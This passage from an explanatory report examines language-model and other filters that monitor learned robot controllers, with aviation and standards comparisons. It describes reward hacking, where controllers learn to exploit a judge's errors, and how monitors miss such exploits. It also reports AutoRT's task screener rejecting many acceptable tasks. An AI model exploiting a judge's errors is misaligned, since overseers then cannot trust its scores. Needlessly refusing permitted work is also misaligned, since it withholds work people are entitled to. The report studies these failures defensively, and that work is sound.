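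Luo and colleagues propose a test to perform before training starts. Engineers run the initial policy, have a person or a simulator label the outcomes, and check whether the judge scores any harmful outcome above the average of the outcomes it could replace. The test requires 120 to 512 runs of the policy, compared with 5,040 for training it once, and was correct in all nine of their studies. For a filter, engineers could look for unsafe actions that earn more reward than the safe alternatives and that the filter often allows. But the test covers only behaviour that the initial policy already shows. The Road Runner exploit took 16 million frames to appear, so an early test would probably have missed it.

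They also repaired the reward without any labels. After each simulated run, software put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, made new images and had Robometer score them. The arm could then gain nothing from opening the wrong drawer. Wrong-object failures ended at 16%, the same as with the true completion signal, and the repaired policies also did well on the real arm. The method needs a simulator that can undo part of a run, so it can't work directly on a filter that receives live camera images.

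*Modification-Considering Value Learning* puts the check inside the learning process. Before accepting a new experience, the algorithm forecasts the policies that would result from training with and without it. If the experience would teach the agent to exploit the reward, the policy forecast with it scores lower, so the algorithm can reject the experience. In tests, the algorithm performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. In one environment, however, it worked only with a model that tracked the true state of the world, and the camera images of a warehouse may not provide that state.

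Audits are a more general option. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a language model against a fixed but imperfect automatic checker. The reward from the checker rose while the share of correct answers fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the decline. For a robot, a person could review a random sample of the actions the filter allowed. Random sampling finds frequent exploits quickly but not rare ones. If an exploit accounts for one allowed action in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 actions has about a 10% chance of including it.

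A second judge is most useful if it fails on different inputs from the first. Another vision-language model given the same camera image may make the same errors, whereas a laser scanner or a conventional shield relies on different information. Engineers also have to avoid using the second judge to compute the reward or to choose between controllers. If they keep retraining until the controller passes the second judge, they are also selecting for controllers that exploit that judge's errors, and they need a fresh test to find out whether the controller is safe.

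## Records from deployed systems and what certification asks for

A filter in daily use runs for years in uncontrolled conditions, so its record can reveal errors that a few weeks of trials would miss. One conventional runtime filter has flown on US Air Force fighters since 2014. It overrides human pilots instead of a learned controller and contains no language model, but it must also intervene rarely and still in time.

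### A filter that overrides fighter pilots

F-16 pilots sometimes pass out in a hard turn or lose their sense of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to prevent these crashes. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) describes how the software combines a digital terrain map with the aircraft's position and velocity to predict whether it will hit the ground. If so, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control once the danger has passed. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the system.

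*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and it protects nobody when it is off. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which were prone to false alarms and useless to an unconscious pilot.

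To find out when a takeover stops being a nuisance, engineers had pilots fly toward terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped the engineers identify those who had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The engineers call the result a nuisance budget, which starts when a pilot would stop considering a takeover a nuisance and ends at the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. Earlier work had defined nuisance by height above the ground, but Lyons and colleagues report that a threshold in seconds works for all aircraft, because the strength of the pull-up already accounts for how each one flies.

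The filter's errors have to fit within the margin of early braking that people will tolerate. Suppose warehouse staff accept braking up to half a second before the last possible moment. At 1.5 m/s, the robot covers 0.75 m in that time. If the filter is uncertain about an obstacle's position by more than 0.75 m, it has to either brake earlier than staff accept or risk braking too late. A filter that takes 2 seconds to decide would far exceed that limit, since a person can walk 2.8 m in that time.

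Fifteen test pilots said the low rate of false alarms was the main reason they trusted the system. But Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who trusts it too much, expecting help every time, may fly more aggressively, much as a learning controller can come to depend on its filter. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as a takeover approaches, which helps pilots anticipate it but could also help them fly closer to the limit.

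### What the count of saves shows

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, credits it in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL notice gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli division gave the same figures in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

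The individual saves are credible because the system takes over so late. Popular Science describes two pilots who had passed out when the system took over, at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both woke during the pull-up and helped with the rest of the recovery.

However, a count of saves doesn't give an error rate. The miss rate also depends on how many aircraft crashed despite the system, and the false-alarm rate depends on the total number of takeovers and flight hours. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but Lyons and colleagues describe this figure as a design goal based on past accidents. Even if the system had succeeded in all 12 of its real emergencies, that record would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

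A civil version shows how much the false-alarm rate can change with the aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* tested NASA software in over 60,000 simulated conditions and found that it prevented 98.5% of collisions. But in recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, the software would have taken over unnecessarily in more than 30% of the flights, especially near airports.

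Part of the difficulty is that the fallback is weaker. Certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A gentler pull-up has to start earlier, when the pilot may just be landing. LeClair and colleagues had few nuisance takeovers in 53 test flights with related NASA software, and suggest that a choice of several escape routes can make up for the gentler pull-up. A stronger fallback could also help the warehouse robot. Doubling the strength of its brakes would cut its stopping distance from 0.75 m to 0.375 m, so the filter could wait longer before intervening.

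### A written constitution for a fleet of office robots

The closest use of a language model on robots in the field is Google DeepMind's *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), which used 53 one-armed, wheeled robots to collect about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four office buildings over seven months. A vision-language model described the scene in front of each robot, and a language model proposed tasks such as picking up a sponge. A language model given a second prompt then screened each task against a "robot constitution" and either rejected it or assigned it to one of three ways of controlling the arm.

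The constitution is a short list of rules. It starts with a version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which is that a robot may not injure a human being. It then forbids lifting anything heavier than a book, as well as tasks that require two arms or involve living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment.

To test the screening, the researchers labelled 259 proposed tasks from 64 scenes. They judged 31 unsuitable, meaning unsafe or beyond the robot's abilities. The language model rejected 17 of the 31 (55%). The published totals imply that it also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks, so most of its rejections were false alarms. These did little harm here because the robot could do another task. The 14 unsuitable tasks it missed were all meant for humans operating the arm remotely, who rejected them.

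The researchers had a language model propose unsafe tasks for scenes with knives, people and lifelike toy animals. The screening prompt caught 34 of 36 when it included the constitution's rules, and only 4 of 36 without them.

However, screening tasks is not filtering actions. The language model gives one verdict before the arm moves. If it approves "pick up the cup", it does not then check whether the arm is about to knock a glass off the table. Most of the motions also came from a simple program:

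| What controlled the arm | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written picking program | 73,293 | 21% |
| Human operator | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2, a learned vision-language-action model | 936 | 4.7% |

Only 1.2% of the attempts used a learned policy, and the researchers ran RT-2 less often because it rarely succeeded. The large total therefore includes little experience of a language model supervising a learned controller.

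Ahn and colleagues relied on separate safeguards, not the constitution, for physical safety. Each robot paused if the force on its joints exceeded a limit, and had a physical emergency stop button. Staff removed dangerous objects in advance. Unless a barrier surrounded the work area, at least one person had to keep all the robots in sight, and each person supervised three to five mobile robots. Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement of Gemini Robotics 1.5 also describes low-level safety systems on the robot, for example for collision avoidance, beneath the model's reasoning about safety. That design is consistent with the company's later warning against using its robotics models for safety-critical work.

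Ramnauth and colleagues used their observer model in three real deployments: small talk, autism therapy at home and calming agitated pupils in schools. In these deployments, one model filters the dialogue another generates. Neither project measures how often a language model wrongly passes or blocks the actions of a reinforcement learning controller in daily use, and the robot trials described earlier took place in laboratories and simulators. Companies may have private records of this, but an engineer can't base a safety case on unpublished logs.

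### Certifying a machine with an untrusted controller

Aviation engineers normally establish safety before a system flies by checking how every component was specified, built and tested. A learned controller doesn't fit this process because nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network. An alternative is to leave the controller unverified and verify a simpler system around it.

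Lui Sha and colleagues developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the machine until a monitor switches control to a simple backup, as in the filters described at the start. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup, and the safety argument is the same as for shields.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, turns this idea into an industry standard. It puts four verified components around an unverified "complex function", which can be a machine-learning controller:

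1. An input manager checks that sensor readings are in range and consistent with one another.
2. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a threshold set inside the actual safety limits.
3. One or more recovery functions can keep the aircraft within those limits.
4. A switch sends commands from either the complex function or a recovery function.

The worse the possible consequences of a failure, the stronger the evidence these components need. The standard also requires engineers to work out the conditions in which the protection applies:

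D = (D_R1 ∪ D_R2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …).

Each D_R is the set of conditions in which one recovery function works, and each D_M is the set in which one monitor can detect trouble. The system is protected only where the two overlap. The warehouse robot's brakes could prevent a collision with a shelf at chest height, but its ankle-level scanner can't detect the shelf. A rear scanner might detect a forklift approaching from behind, but braking wouldn't help. Both cases lie outside D, and the standard forbids using the system there.

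The standard also requires engineers to account for the total delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, including a language model's response time if it serves as the monitor. It recommends, but does not require, keeping the false-alarm rate acceptable and preventing rapid switching between the controller and the backup. It also advises against using a filter to compensate for a poorly designed controller.

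A language model that judges actions would be part of the safety monitor, so engineers would have to verify it to the required level. It is much easier to put a verified braking filter last, as recommended in the section on proofs, and treat the controller and the language model together as the complex function. Engineers can then update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, which ASTM lists as a benefit, but the language model then does not count toward the safety approval.

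ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. It is a voluntary standard written mainly for drones, and following it isn't enough to earn approval. Its worked examples include ground-collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot. The NASA software that LeClair and colleagues tested also uses this kind of structure. In their proposal, which is not FAA policy, the collision system sends requests to a certified autopilot, which limits how sharply the aircraft manoeuvres. A faulty request can then cause only a normal manoeuvre, though that can still become dangerous if the pilot doesn't respond in time.

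### Rules for machinery and robots

Ground robots come under different rules. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation of 2023 addresses safety functions that learn. It is set to apply from 20 January 2027, so in early December 2026 manufacturers still work under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which doesn't mention machine learning.

The new regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. A language model that vetoes a robot's motions to protect people could fall into this category, although it is less clear how the term applies to a model that stays fixed after training. The regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and area of movement. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and manufacturers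 must keep this data for a year so that authorities can check it. These records could help fill the gap in field data, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish them.

International standards add numerical targets. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 and relies on performance levels for functions such as emergency stops and speed limits. Under ISO 13849, level *d* means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. That figure mainly concerns random hardware faults, and the standard has separate requirements for how engineers specify, write and test software. A language model's mistakes are not random hardware faults, so running the model on a reliable computer would not be enough to meet the requirement.

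### How many clean trials a safety claim needs

Engineers could instead try to establish a language model's reliability by counting failures. If each independent trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

For 50 trials without a failure, this gives the 6% mentioned in the section on simulations. The approximation is slightly too high for small samples, so the table gives the exact bound for each sample, assuming it contained no failures.

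| Trials | Example of a sample this size | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | FOREWARN, apparently, for each task and instruction | 26% |
| 40 | Brunke and colleagues' remote-control runs with each filter | 7.2% |
| 100 | Unsafe commands given to SafeGate | 3.0% |
| 500 | Sinha and colleagues' simulated drone flights | 0.6% |
| 936 | RT-2's attempts in AutoRT | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | Needed for a bound of one in a million | 0.0001% |

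If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million trials. AutoRT collected about 11,000 attempts a month, and at that pace 3 million would take about 23 years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the requirement to 4.7 million trials. Showing by testing alone that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours would take 3 million hours without one, or 342 years of continuous operation on one machine.

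Engineers can shorten the test by staging hazards. If a hazard occurs in one trial in 100, three million ordinary trials would include about 30,000 hazards. If the filter instead handles 30,000 staged hazards without a miss, its miss rate is below about one in 10,000, which again limits accidents to one in a million trials. This works only if engineers know how often real hazards occur. The staged hazards must also be as varied and difficult as the real ones, because testing the filter on 30,000 images of the same ladder would reveal very little about how it handles spilled oil.

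Ordinary trials can also fail to be independent, so 40 runs in one kitchen provide less information than 40 runs in different kitchens. Replacing the language model also restarts the count, because the new model may make different mistakes. If a provider replaced its model every three months, a fleet working at AutoRT's pace could complete about 33,000 attempts with each version. Even if none failed, those attempts would only show that the failure rate was below about one in 11,000.
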